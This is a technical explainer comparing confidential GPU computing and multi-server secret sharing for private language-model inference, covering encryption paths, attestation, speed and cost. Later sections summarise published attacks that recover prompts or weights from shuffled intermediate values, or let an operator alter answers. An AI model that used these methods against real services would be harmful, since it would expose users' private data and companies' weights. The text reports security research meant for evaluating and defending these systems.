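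For large transfers such as weights, this account is partly inferred. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles those transfers, and its main components are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the copy-engine keys and call encryption functions, but they present the rest of the path as reasoned speculation. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, provide more direct evidence from a newer GPU, the B200. They moved 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU while monitoring the CPU's decryption function. The function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 gibibytes, slightly more than the whole transfer, so the bulk data was encrypted when it crossed the link, at least in that direction.

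Once the model is loaded, the hospital can send its notes. Its software encrypts them with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and the encrypted connection must end inside the confidential virtual machine. If it ended at an ordinary web server in front, as many cloud connections do, that server could read the notes before passing them on. To prevent this, the virtual machine often creates its own key pair at startup and puts a fingerprint of the public key in its attestation report. The hospital's software checks the report and then encrypts only to that key.

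Inside the virtual machine, the program decrypts the notes, turns them into token numbers and sends these to the GPU through the staging buffer. The GPU runs all the model's layers and keeps its cache of earlier tokens in its own memory. While the GPU writes the summary, only a few kilobytes per token cross the link, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). The virtual machine turns the returned token numbers back into words and encrypts them for the hospital before they reach the network card.

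The CPU also sends commands to the GPU, which would reveal a good deal about the work if the operator could read them. Gu and colleagues intercepted the management commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor, and identified them from a list of 1,588 types. The commands and replies were encrypted, but their headers, which include sequence numbers and markers for the next item to read or write, were not. An operator could watch the markers to follow the activity, or change them so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands, although the commands would stay unreadable.

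The team also found smaller leaks. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less, so an observer can infer something about a transfer's size from its timing. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so some of its "finished" signals can be read and tampered with. None of these problems exposed a prompt or a weight. Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia and attribute them to older software that the company has had to adapt piece by piece.

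### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Published descriptions disagree about whether data is encrypted while it is in the GPU's memory. The GPU keeps weights and prompts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's HBM as unprotected and says that its successor, the B100, encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid write that weights and data stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory. Nvidia's H100 white paper adds to the confusion by briefly mentioning keys that encrypt and decrypt "GPU memories".

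The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. The same white paper explains that the GPU copies data into its internal memory, decrypts it and processes it. The paper's physical security goals mention probes on the PCIe link and on the CPU's memory modules, but not on HBM. Gu and colleagues also conclude that code and data must be readable in the GPU's memory while it runs. The firewall and the copy engines keep other software out, so a cloud administrator cannot get the weights by requesting them from the GPU, even though they are stored there unencrypted.

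Blackwell, the generation that includes the B100 and B200, works the same way. *Confidential LLM Inference* could not test its claim, because no cloud company then offered a B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that HBM holds readable weights on both generations because the GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting each access would slow it down too much. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs models on both generations, also describe HBM as unencrypted. Even Asad and Grunseid's own list of encrypted paths includes the PCIe link, the command channel and the links between GPUs, but not HBM.

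The difference matters only to someone with physical access and considerable skill. CPU memory usually comes in modules that plug into the motherboard, where a technician can fit a probe. To tap HBM, an attacker would have to open the GPU's package and reach the connections inside. Nvidia does not promise to protect against such attacks, and Gu and colleagues expect an attempt would very likely destroy the chip.

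### From Hopper to Blackwell

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers split them across several, often eight in one server. These GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token over Nvidia's NVLink connections, which therefore need protection too.

Hopper, the H100's generation, only partly protects the NVLink connections between GPUs. Its first confidential software gave a virtual machine a single GPU. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine, and attestation covers the switches too. Nvidia left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode for speed. No other customer shares the links, but someone who taps them inside the server could read the traffic.

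Blackwell has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, designed to work at close to the link's full speed, but software support came later than the chips. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer who started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear, and learned that support would come in a later release. A customer then confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver version 590. By mid-2026 Nvidia listed encrypted NVLink for up to eight GPUs on both the B200 and the B300. Its next platform, Vera Rubin, is meant to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

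The PCIe link is further behind. Blackwell was designed to work without staging buffers, which are slow because the CPU has to encrypt every block in software and copy it an extra time. Two standards, TDISP and IDE, would let the virtual machine accept the GPU as a trusted device and give it direct access to read private memory, while hardware at each end of the link encrypted the traffic. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

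The operating system also has to support link encryption and device authentication. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, a set of changes for Linux 6.19, explains that a protected component has to install the keys, rather than the host's ordinary driver, so that a confidential virtual machine can later check with that component whether the device can be trusted. On AMD servers the component is firmware on a separate processor, and on Intel servers it is software in a protected mode of the CPU. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, was the first version with support for both features.

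Later that month, Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, submitted AMD's next set of changes and listed four phases: encrypting the link, letting the virtual machine lock and accept a device, giving the device access to private memory, and attesting the device. His changes covered the second phase, but staging buffers can be removed only after the third. Intel's changes, a parallel *PCI/TSM* series, still dealt only with link encryption. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found staging buffers in use on B200s with version 595 of Nvidia's driver.

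| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300), mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | Readable, behind access control | Readable, behind access control |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers; direct access awaits software |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted in Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted in hardware |
| GPUs per virtual machine | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | Up to eight |

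### A known program is not always a safe one

Attestation gives the hospital and the AI company the same fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine, but it is more useful to the AI company. The AI company built the image, so it knows what the program does, and a matching fingerprint confirms that nobody has altered it. The hospital did not build the image and cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the program logs its prompts.

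In Nvidia's reference design, the virtual machine image is itself encrypted, which suits an AI company with trade secrets in its software. But unless the company also publishes the code, the hospital cannot examine the software it is trusting.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's remedy is for outsiders to read the source code and build the program themselves, but this works only if every build is identical. Builds usually differ because compilers insert dates and folder names, and a slightly different version of a library changes the output. A single changed bit changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the program. To make the build reproducible, the publisher fixes the version of every tool and library and removes the dates. Anyone can then compile the published code and compare its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report.

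After that, a reviewer for the hospital would have to read the code, looking for logs and crash reports that include prompts, for remote logins, and for connections to other machines. Under Nvidia's rule, every component that can read prompts, answers, weights, the cache or details about the request must be inside the attested boundary. The reviewer would also check whether the program can download and run new code after it starts. Attestation usually happens only once, at startup, so code added later would not change the fingerprint.

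Published code can cover the whole virtual machine except Nvidia's closed parts, which include the firmware of the GPU's security processors and much of CUDA. Nvidia supplies the correct values for the GPU's firmware, so a match shows that the GPU runs a version Nvidia released. Outsiders cannot rebuild that firmware from source, and they have to rely on Nvidia's statements and what researchers can observe from outside to learn what it does.

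## How much speed and money does each approach cost?

A confidential GPU typically produces a few percent fewer tokens per second than the same GPU in ordinary mode, or about a third fewer if the serving software is poorly suited to it. Three-party computation took more than three minutes to produce one token in PUMA's test with LLaMA-7B, a small model by current standards. PUMA ran on CPUs, though, so part of the gap comes from the hardware rather than secret sharing.

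### Two hundred seconds for one token

For the LLaMA-7B test, Dong and colleagues rented three servers, each with 128 virtual processors and 1 terabyte of memory. They measured three combinations of prompt and answer length:

| Prompt | Answer | Time | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 token | 122 s | 0.907 GB |
| 8 tokens | 1 token | 200 s | 1.794 GB |
| 8 tokens | 2 tokens | 365 s | 3.857 GB |

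Dong and colleagues report the same times, to the millisecond, in their 2023 preprint and 2025 journal article, so the article appears to reprint the original measurements. Only the descriptions of the network differ. The preprint lists a bandwidth of "20GB" and a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds, while the journal article lists 20 gigabits per second and 0.15 milliseconds. The journal's figures are probably correct, since engineers normally state network speeds in gigabits.

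Most of the 200 seconds must have gone on computing, because sending data and waiting for replies take far less time. The 1.794 gigabytes sent are 14.4 gigabits, which take 0.7 seconds at 20 gigabits per second, or less than 0.4% of the total. At 1 gigabit per second they would take 14 seconds, or about 7%. Even 100,000 consecutive round trips would take just 15 seconds on this network. For every multiplication in the original model, each of PUMA's servers performs three, on 64-bit whole numbers, whereas ordinary serving software uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Dong and colleagues expect that GPUs and shorter numbers could eventually bring the time down to seconds.

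The network slows the computation more when the servers are farther apart. Dong and colleagues timed softmax on a 128 × 1,024 table of numbers over two slower connections. It took 0.55 seconds at 5 gigabits per second with a 1.5-millisecond round trip, and 2.5 seconds at 400 megabits per second with a 10-millisecond round trip. GELU slowed by a similar factor, from 0.46 to 2.3 seconds.

Longer prompts also take more time. Going from four tokens to eight added 78 seconds, or about 20 seconds per token. If that rate held, a hospital that submitted 1,000 tokens of patient notes would wait more than five hours for the first word of the summary. This extrapolates far beyond eight tokens, but the preprint's times for a small GPT-2 model also grew roughly linearly between 16 and 64 tokens.

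The second token of the answer took another 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes of traffic. At the rate of the first two rows, processing nine tokens from scratch would produce about 2.0 gigabytes. PUMA therefore seems to have reprocessed the whole text for the second token, whereas ordinary serving software keeps a cache. A cache might reduce the traffic for each later token to about 0.2 gigabytes.

### Faster designs, with large keys

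Later three-party designs are faster, although the evidence comes from smaller models. Cheng and colleagues report that Mosformer cuts online time by a factor of 1.2 to 9 compared with rivals including PUMA, even though it also resists malicious servers. Online time starts when the prompt arrives, so it excludes work the servers can do in advance. Cheng and colleagues tested BERT and GPT-2, and they report that PUMA takes around 20 seconds per token on the smallest GPT-2, which has roughly a fiftieth as many weights as LLaMA-7B. A ninefold speedup would still leave about two seconds per token.

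The GPU systems SIGMA and FuseFSS get much closer to usable speeds on LLaMA-7B, but they divide the work differently, with two servers doing the computing and a third party, the dealer, preparing random material for them beforehand. Both systems use function secret sharing, which splits a function, such as a comparison, into two keys.

Suppose the servers hold the number 5 in hidden form, modulo 256, and need to know whether it is less than 8. The dealer has chosen a random mask, say 200, and given each server a piece of it. The servers add the mask to the hidden number and reveal the sum, 205. They can't work out the hidden number from this sum because they don't know the mask. The original number is less than 8 exactly when the sum is between 200 and 207. The dealer has encoded that range in two keys, and neither server can learn the range from its own key. Each server applies its key to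 205 and gets one random-looking bit, and the two bits differ only if the sum is in the range. The online work therefore doesn't include the long chain of carries that makes comparisons slow in other protocols.

A mask works only once, because two numbers with the same mask would reveal their difference. The dealer therefore has to make new keys for every comparison in every layer, each time the model runs. *FuseFSS* gives the resulting sizes for LLaMA-7B:

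| | PUMA | SIGMA | FuseFSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Three CPU servers | Two GPUs | Two GPUs |
| Network | 20 Gb/s, 0.15 ms | GPU test without simulated network | GPU test without simulated network |
| Time, short prompt | 200 s (8 tokens) | 6.1 s (16 tokens) | 5.6 s (16 tokens) |
| Time, 64-token prompt | Not reported | 10.9 s | 8.9 s |
| Making the keys, 16 tokens | No large keys | 4.3 s | 3.9 s |
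| Size of the keys, 16 tokens | No large keys | 72 GB | 69 GB |
| Model weights | Hidden | Hidden by design | Public by default |

FuseFSS is about 36 times faster than PUMA, even though its prompt was twice as long, but the comparison favors FuseFSS. It ran on recent GPUs, its time excludes making and delivering the keys, and its weights are public unless the operator adds further protection, which an AI company with a secret model would need.

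The size of the keys is the most awkward part. Sending 69 gigabytes of keys over PUMA's 20-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 28 seconds, five times as long as the online computation. A 64-token prompt needs 134 gigabytes. Judging from the three prompt lengths in the FuseFSS tests, the keys take up roughly 48 gigabytes plus 1.4 gigabytes per token, so they would still be large with a cache.

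Dong and colleagues report that their own system, PUMA, is faster than its rival SIGMA when the time to deliver SIGMA's keys is included. For a BERT model and a 128-token sentence, SIGMA's dealer has to send 16.7 gigabytes of keys to each server, which takes 53 seconds at 5 gigabits per second and over 11 minutes at 400 megabits per second. The arithmetic is sound, but the keys do not depend on the prompt, so the dealer could send them overnight. This would shorten the hospital's wait, but somebody would still have to pay for the traffic and storage.

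A realistic network slows the online work as well. *FuseFSS* projects that its BERT-base time would rise from 1.15 seconds to 3.4 seconds on a local network, and to 9.9 seconds on a wide-area network with a 4-millisecond round trip. Those totals imply about 1,100 rounds of communication, or about 90 for each of the model's 12 layers. With a 50-millisecond round trip, which is plausible between distant data centres, the waiting alone would take 55 seconds.

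Two-party systems without a dealer avoid the large keys but are slower. One such system, BumbleBee, may need more than 13 minutes to generate one LLaMA-7B token from an eight-token prompt, according to Dong and colleagues.

### Where a confidential GPU loses time

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic inside a GPU, because the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The delays come from communication with the CPU and with other GPUs.

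A GPU acts on commands from the CPU, such as multiplying two matrices, and generating one token can take hundreds of commands. Normally the CPU writes the commands into a queue in its own memory, and the GPU reads them from there. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so every command takes the encrypted route. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

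They then wrote a test program that imitates a language model generating the next token for eight requests at once. Each step takes 181 commands. When the program sent them one by one, a step took 2.64 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.36 in confidential mode, or 2.41 times as long. Nvidia's software lets a program record a sequence of commands as a "CUDA graph" and replay it with a single command. With the entire step in one graph, it took 2.50 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 2.59 in confidential mode, or 1.04 times as long.

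Multiplying 181 commands by 12 microseconds gives 2.2 milliseconds, which is less than the 3.7 milliseconds that confidential mode added. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds on a machine with eight GPUs. Verma and Drean found a similar slowdown on the newer B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds per command. They attribute most of it to preparations before the encryption rather than the encryption itself, and say only Nvidia can explain the details.

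Real serving programs rarely fit a whole step into one graph. vLLM, which is widely used, breaks its graph at every attention layer, leaving about 185 commands per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a 9-billion-weight model on it with eight simultaneous requests, output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The extra time per step is fixed, so it matters less in larger batches. Asad and Grunseid expect a loss of about 15% at the batch sizes typical of commercial services.

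A second delay comes at the end of each step, when the GPU returns the new tokens to the CPU. Normally the serving program starts this copy and prepares the next step without waiting for it to finish. In confidential mode the program has to wait, so the GPU sits idle. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, Asad and Grunseid saw output drop from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, or 39%. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and it used less electricity as a result.

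The fix is to move the copying to a separate thread so the main program can continue. With this change and full graphs, a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 ran within 1% of its ordinary speed in the main test. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median speed loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Most of the 30–40% penalty therefore comes from software written for ordinary GPUs, and engineers can remove that part by changing the software.

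Encrypting the links between Blackwell GPUs slows a model that is split across them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10% less bandwidth when GPUs combined their results, and a delay of 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 for small messages. With the links encrypted, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, produced about 3% less output on eight GPUs and 1.5% less on four, where fewer GPUs took part in each exchange.

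The loss also depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, it was 14% for 256-token answers and 1% for 2,048-token answers. Reading a prompt involves large exchanges between the GPUs, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. The hospital sends long notes and wants short summaries, so its loss will probably exceed the 1–3% in Asad and Grunseid's summary. In one of their tests, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, the loss was 3.9%.

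Starting a server also takes longer. Verma and Drean found that the usual fast route from CPU to GPU slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 on a B300. Loading a terabyte of weights through one such connection would take one and a half to four minutes instead of 18 seconds. This delay occurs each time the company starts or swaps a model, not with every request.

### How much do the tests agree?

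Several of the published figures come from Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid), Tinfoil (Verma and Drean) and Nvidia, which all sell confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* comes from a university, ETH Zurich. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented Google Cloud server for Mozilla's Anonym.

| Test | GPU and model | Loss of output in confidential mode |
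|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, Llama 2 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | About 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Nvidia, adapted software | B300s, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |

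In Nvidia's table, performance averages about 96% of normal across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two combinations reach the 98% that Nvidia advertises. The loss never exceeded 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts, but it reached 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts. Nvidia used serving software with the changes described above, so a customer who installs a standard version may get lower performance.

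Verma and Drean measured the delay between one token and the next. With vLLM, confidential mode increased that delay by about 30% on a busy server and by more than 100% on a quiet one. With Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, the increase was as low as 1%. Their company sells confidential inference and has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, so the high figures deserve some weight.

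On the H100, Wang and colleagues found a loss of 15% of normal output, larger than the Zurich team found. They report it as 17.7% because they divide the gap by the confidential result. They sent ten requests per second to a server that could finish about one and a half, so their figures are for a machine at full capacity with a long queue. They did not trace the cause, and the serving software may account for much of the difference. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity on similar servers.

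### The cost of 1,000 tokens

PUMA and Wang et al. both tested models with about 7 billion weights, which allows a rough comparison of what a 1,000-token answer would cost.

PUMA took 164 seconds to generate its second token. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 45.6 hours on three servers, or 137 server-hours. These figures are probably too low, because the text grows with every token and PUMA appears to reprocess all of it.

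The confidential H100 generated about 25 tokens per second for each user, so a 1,000-token answer takes 40 seconds once the server starts on it. The GPU answers about 50 other requests during that time. Its total output was 1,239 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens use 0.8 seconds of the server's time.

For FuseFSS, multiplying the 16-token result by 1,000 gives an online time of about an hour and a half on two GPU servers. The dealer would need another 1.1 hours to make keys. These estimates leave out network time and the growth of the text.

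Rental prices vary by provider and contract, so the last row below simply assumes $10 an hour for every machine.

| For 1,000 tokens | PUMA | FuseFSS | Confidential H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's waiting time | 46 hours | 1.5 hours, with keys ready | 40 seconds |
| Machine time | 137 server-hours | 4.2 server-hours, including the dealer | 0.8 server-seconds |
| Data sent between the parties | 2 TB | 69 TB of keys, plus online traffic | None |
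| Cost at $10 per machine-hour | $1,370 | $42 | $0.0022 |

On the same assumption, an H100 in ordinary mode would cost $0.0019, so confidentiality adds $0.0003 per 1,000 tokens, though a cloud company might charge extra for confidential machines. PUMA costs about 600,000 times as much as the confidential GPU. A GPU server usually rents for more than a CPU server, but even if the GPU server's hourly price were ten times as high, PUMA would cost about 60,000 times as much.

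Secret sharing accounts for only part of that ratio. A factor of three comes from using three servers, and a factor of about 50 comes from serving many requests at once, which the GPU does and PUMA did not test. The remaining factor of about 4,000 comes from both the protocol and the difference between CPUs and GPUs.

*Confidential LLM Inference* helps to separate those two because it also tested Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size, on CPUs. With 1,024-token prompts, one 32-core Intel processor in confidential mode produced each token in well under 0.2 seconds. PUMA's 164 seconds are more than 800 times as long, although each of its servers had 128 virtual processors and the prompt was only eight tokens. The Intel chip was newer and had special circuits for matrix arithmetic, which can make language models two to six times faster. Dividing by six to allow for this still leaves PUMA more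 than 130 times slower on broadly similar hardware.

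## What must users trust in the three-server approach?

The hospital and the AI company must trust that no two of the three servers will pool the data they hold. For Mosformer, Cheng and colleagues make the usual assumption that an attacker controls at most one server. Under that assumption, the attacker learns nothing about the prompt, the answer or the weights beyond their sizes and the timing of messages.

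Anyone who controls two of the three servers can read every prompt, answer and weight in full, because any two servers together hold all three parts of each. The two operators can copy the parts and add them together on a separate machine, even months later, so neither the third operator nor the hospital would see any sign of it.

The weights are exposed for longer than the prompts, because a server can delete its pieces of a prompt after returning the answer but keeps its pieces of the weights for as long as the service runs. An intruder who copies one server's pieces in January and another's in June can combine them to recover the weights without controlling two servers at once. To prevent this, the operators can regularly refresh the pieces by adding random numbers that sum to zero, so that pieces from January can't be combined with pieces from June.

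The hospital can check that it has reached three differently named servers, but it must rely on contracts, audits and reputations to trust that the companies running them aren't sharing data. No signature can prove this, whereas a confidential GPU can sign a report about its own state. *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls the honest-majority and semi-honest models "overly idealistic". The paper promotes an alternative, but whether its criticism is fair depends on who runs the servers.

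### Who could control two servers?

The weakest arrangement puts all three machines in one cloud. Dong and colleagues tested PUMA this way at Alibaba. *Privformer* (Akimoto, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) used three Amazon servers, which in one test were in Ohio, Tokyo and London. Distance does not help, because one company still has access to all three. A single court order to that company or one stolen administrator's account would be enough to expose the data. This setup is fine for measuring speed, but it gives the hospital no protection from the cloud company.

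If three different cloud companies run the servers, as Dong and colleagues recommend, a dishonest employee at one of them cannot read anything, and an intruder has to break into two well-defended companies. Governments are harder to exclude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the data is abroad. Choosing companies from different countries would make it harder for a government to obtain the data, but the longer distances would slow every round of communication.

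The hospital needs three separate administrators as well as three separate cloud companies. If an AI company rented all three machines, it would have the passwords to every server and could read the prompts.

The AI company might run one server itself and leave the other two to outsiders. This weakens the hospital's protection, because the AI company then needs only one partner to read the notes. It also does little to protect the AI company's weights, since the two outside servers together hold all three parts and can combine them without the company's consent. Likewise, a hospital that runs one server can't stop the other two from reconstructing its notes.

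A consortium could choose operators with opposing interests, such as a hospital association, an AI industry body and a university. Bribing two of them would be difficult if each would harm its own members by colluding. But such organisations usually have smaller security teams than Amazon or Google. And if all three rent their servers from the same cloud provider, that provider can read everything.

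In all these arrangements, the three servers must run compatible programs, which is easiest if they all install the same one. PUMA, for example, runs on SecretFlow-SPU, an open-source framework from Ant Group. Anyone who slipped a malicious update into such a framework could compromise all three servers without any operator colluding. Operators can reduce this risk by reviewing the code, building it themselves and installing updates at different times.

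The hospital must also trust the software it uses to split the prompt. If the AI company supplies that software, a hidden function could send the company a complete copy of the prompt. The software also needs unpredictable random numbers, because a server that could predict the piece it didn't receive would have all three.

### Non-colluding servers in practice

Organisations have run such arrangements for years, but for much simpler calculations. In January 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers traded rights to grow sugar beet in an auction that used three-server computation. Their bids could have shown how profitable each farm was, which would have helped Danisco, the only company that bought their beet, negotiate prices. Danisco ran one server, the growers' association ran another and the researchers who built the system ran the third. The growers' association therefore had a reason not to help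 Danisco read the bids.

Mozilla uses a two-server system, Prio, to add up statistics from its Firefox browser without either server seeing an individual user's data. In the first tests, in 2018, Mozilla ran both servers, so users had to trust Mozilla alone. In 2023 it announced that the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, which also runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, would run one of the servers independently. It seems that finding a suitable operator can take longer than getting the protocol to work.

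The beet auction needed about half an hour of computing, whereas a language model service needs three sets of expensive machines running day and night. Few non-profits could donate that much computing. The AI company would presumably pay all three operators, which would give it some influence over them.

### When a server sends wrong numbers

PUMA's proof covers operators who copy data but follow the protocol, not a server that changes its messages. In the earlier multiplication of 5 by 7, server 0 should send the piece 249 to server 2. If it sends 250 and also keeps 250 for itself, the three pieces add up to 36 instead of 35. All the pieces look random, so the other servers can't detect the change.

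An operator could use this to change an answer without reading it. The model's last step produces one hidden score for each token in the vocabulary, always in the same order, so the operator knows which score belongs to "no" and can add a large number to it. The hospital would get a summary with "no" in the wrong place and could not tell that anyone had interfered.

In some protocols, a server can also learn secrets this way. Suppose a server adds an error to the result of one of the GELU formulas. If that formula doesn't apply, the protocol cancels its result along with the error, and the answer is normal. If it does apply, the answer may turn into nonsense, and the hospital's software will probably repeat the request. From the repeat, the operator can infer roughly how large one internal number was. One such fact is of little use, but an operator could collect many.

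Mosformer uses hidden tags to catch these changes. The servers jointly choose a random key that none of them knows, say 83 (real keys are much longer), and multiply the result by it to get a hidden tag. For a result of 35, the tag is 2,905, or 89 modulo 256. If a server changes the result to 36, the tag should become 172, but the server can't work that out without knowing the key. The servers check that the result and tag match, and stop if they don't. The servers also prepare comparison keys for one another, and check these before use because a faulty key would give false comparisons.

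Cheng and colleagues measured Mosformer with and without its checks, and set the results beside published figures for PUMA. These are for GPT-2 with a 64-token prompt:

| | PUMA, semi-honest | Mosformer, semi-honest | Mosformer, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online time, 0.4 ms network delay | 38 s | 5.7 s | 17 s |
| Online time, 40 ms network delay | 358 s | 65 s | 175 s |
| Online traffic | 7.8 GB | 0.45 GB | 3.1 GB |
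| Preparation time, 0.4 ms delay | None | 33 s | 55 s |
| Preparation time, 40 ms delay | None | 419 s | 678 s |
| Preparation traffic | None | 20 GB | 34 GB |

The checks roughly triple Mosformer's online time and multiply its online traffic by nearly seven. For BERT, they multiply online time by 2.4 and online traffic by 4. Preparation grows by about two-thirds for both models.

Even with the checks, Mosformer takes about half of PUMA's time once the prompt has arrived. Including preparation, it takes about twice as long: 72 seconds against PUMA's 38 on the fast network, and 853 against 358 on the slow one. The servers can prepare while idle, but a busy service has little idle time. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that running modern large language models under cryptography is still impractical.

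Privformer's figures are less useful for judging how much malicious security slows computation, because Akimoto and colleagues assumed semi-honest servers in their tests, even though Privformer is built on Falcon, which can resist malicious ones. Processing a 64-word sentence took 19 minutes with the servers in one region and 7.23 hours with them on three continents. When Cheng and colleagues rebuilt Privformer with protection against malicious servers, it was 4.2 to 5.3 times slower than Mosformer on a small transformer. *SMASH*, by Lv, Zhang and colleagues, presents another maliciously secure framework, designed for large language models.

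None of these checks protects against collusion. They catch a server that sends wrong numbers, but two operators can compare their copies while still sending correct ones.

### When a server stops

If one server fails, the other two cannot finish the request, even though together they hold every piece of the data. Multiplying x by y requires the product x₀·y₂. Server 0 lacks y₂ and server 1 lacks x₀, so only server 2 can compute it. The remaining servers could exchange their pieces and calculate normally, but then they could read the data.

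Three operators therefore give a less reliable service than one. If each server works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work at once 99.7% of the time. The service would be interrupted for more than two hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single server.

Mosformer offers "security with abort", meaning the servers stop when a check fails. A hostile operator can't get a false answer accepted, but it can block every request by failing the checks on purpose. Security with abort does not require the protocol to identify the culprit, so the other operators may not know whom to replace.

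An operator might also go bankrupt or demand more money. The weights would survive its departure, because each piece it held is also on another server. Each remaining server can give a replacement server one of the two pieces it needs, so no one has to reassemble the weights. But the departed operator may have kept its old pieces, so the remaining servers should refresh theirs at the same time.

### Shortcuts that reveal shuffled values

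Functions such as softmax and GELU are very slow to compute on hidden numbers, so several research groups have tried computing them on visible numbers in a random order. One party receives the shuffled intermediate values, applies the function with ordinary arithmetic and returns the results. Shuffling doesn't affect GELU because it treats each number separately. Softmax also works on a shuffled row, as long as someone restores the order afterwards.

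*PermLLM* (2024) gives the shuffled values to the user. In STIP, the AI company shuffles its weights before handing them to a rented server, and the user shuffles the numbers representing the prompt to match. *CENTAUR* (2024) adds secret sharing to STIP for most of the attention part, but still reveals shuffled values for the slow functions. All three papers argue that an attacker would have to try too many orders. PermLLM's attention scores alone have more than 2¹¹⁷ possible orders.

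Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) found in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that an attacker can recover the prompt without trying every permutation. The attacker uses a copy of the model to guess the prompt one token at a time. Most language models read from left to right, so the first token's intermediate values don't depend on the rest of the prompt. An attacker can compute those values for each token in the vocabulary and look for a match. Shuffling the values doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can sort both lists before comparing them. After finding the first token, the attacker repeats the process for the second.

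On two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the attack perfectly recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of 1,000 test prompts, depending on the model and layer. The prompts had at most 50 tokens, and the shuffling was the strongest tested, reordering both the tokens and the numbers for each token. *Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version, reports that the attack also works against defences that add noise.

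The attacker has to be able to run the model. In STIP and Centaur, the server has shuffled weights but not the table that turns tokens into numbers. Thomas and colleagues argue that the missing table is a weak obstacle because many models reuse it in their last layer, which the server has.

PermLLM avoids this danger, since the user who receives the shuffled values already knows the prompt. But the user is not supposed to learn the weights. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered the weights from the values such a user sees. They sent the same prompt repeatedly, and tiny rounding errors made the intermediate values differ slightly each time. Corresponding values stayed close enough to match across differently shuffled lists. The researchers then used the values from before and after a layer to set up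 linear equations, which they solved to get the layer's weights in a different but equally usable order.

Li and colleagues copied Pythia-70m, which took 32,768 queries, and GPT-2. Their copy of GPT-2 at first had a perplexity of 47.9, against the original's 21.1, but at most six minutes of extra training closed nearly the whole gap. They estimated that the queries would cost less than a dollar at the prices of ordinary, unencrypted services. A private service would probably charge more and respond more slowly. At three seconds per query, the speed given in PermLLM's title, 32,768 queries would take about 27 hours. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues say that the copies become less accurate as models grow.

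Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, identified a more general flaw in relying on the number of possible orders for security. If a prompt repeats one token, its rows of numbers are identical, so shuffling them changes nothing. In KV-Cloak, a system that scrambles a model's cache, only one added marker row still moves, so a block of 16 tokens has 16 distinguishable orders instead of about 21 trillion. An attacker can use these to work out the secret settings and then unscramble other users' data. The attack recovered all the tokens in 3,000 real prompts but not their order within each block, so Yi and colleagues used a language model to infer it. In a test on 602 prompts, this produced readable text close in meaning to the originals. Changing the settings stopped the attack until the attacker worked out the new ones in the same way. Yi and colleagues found the same reduction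 in distinguishable orders in PermLLM's shuffling, but did not recover prompts from it.

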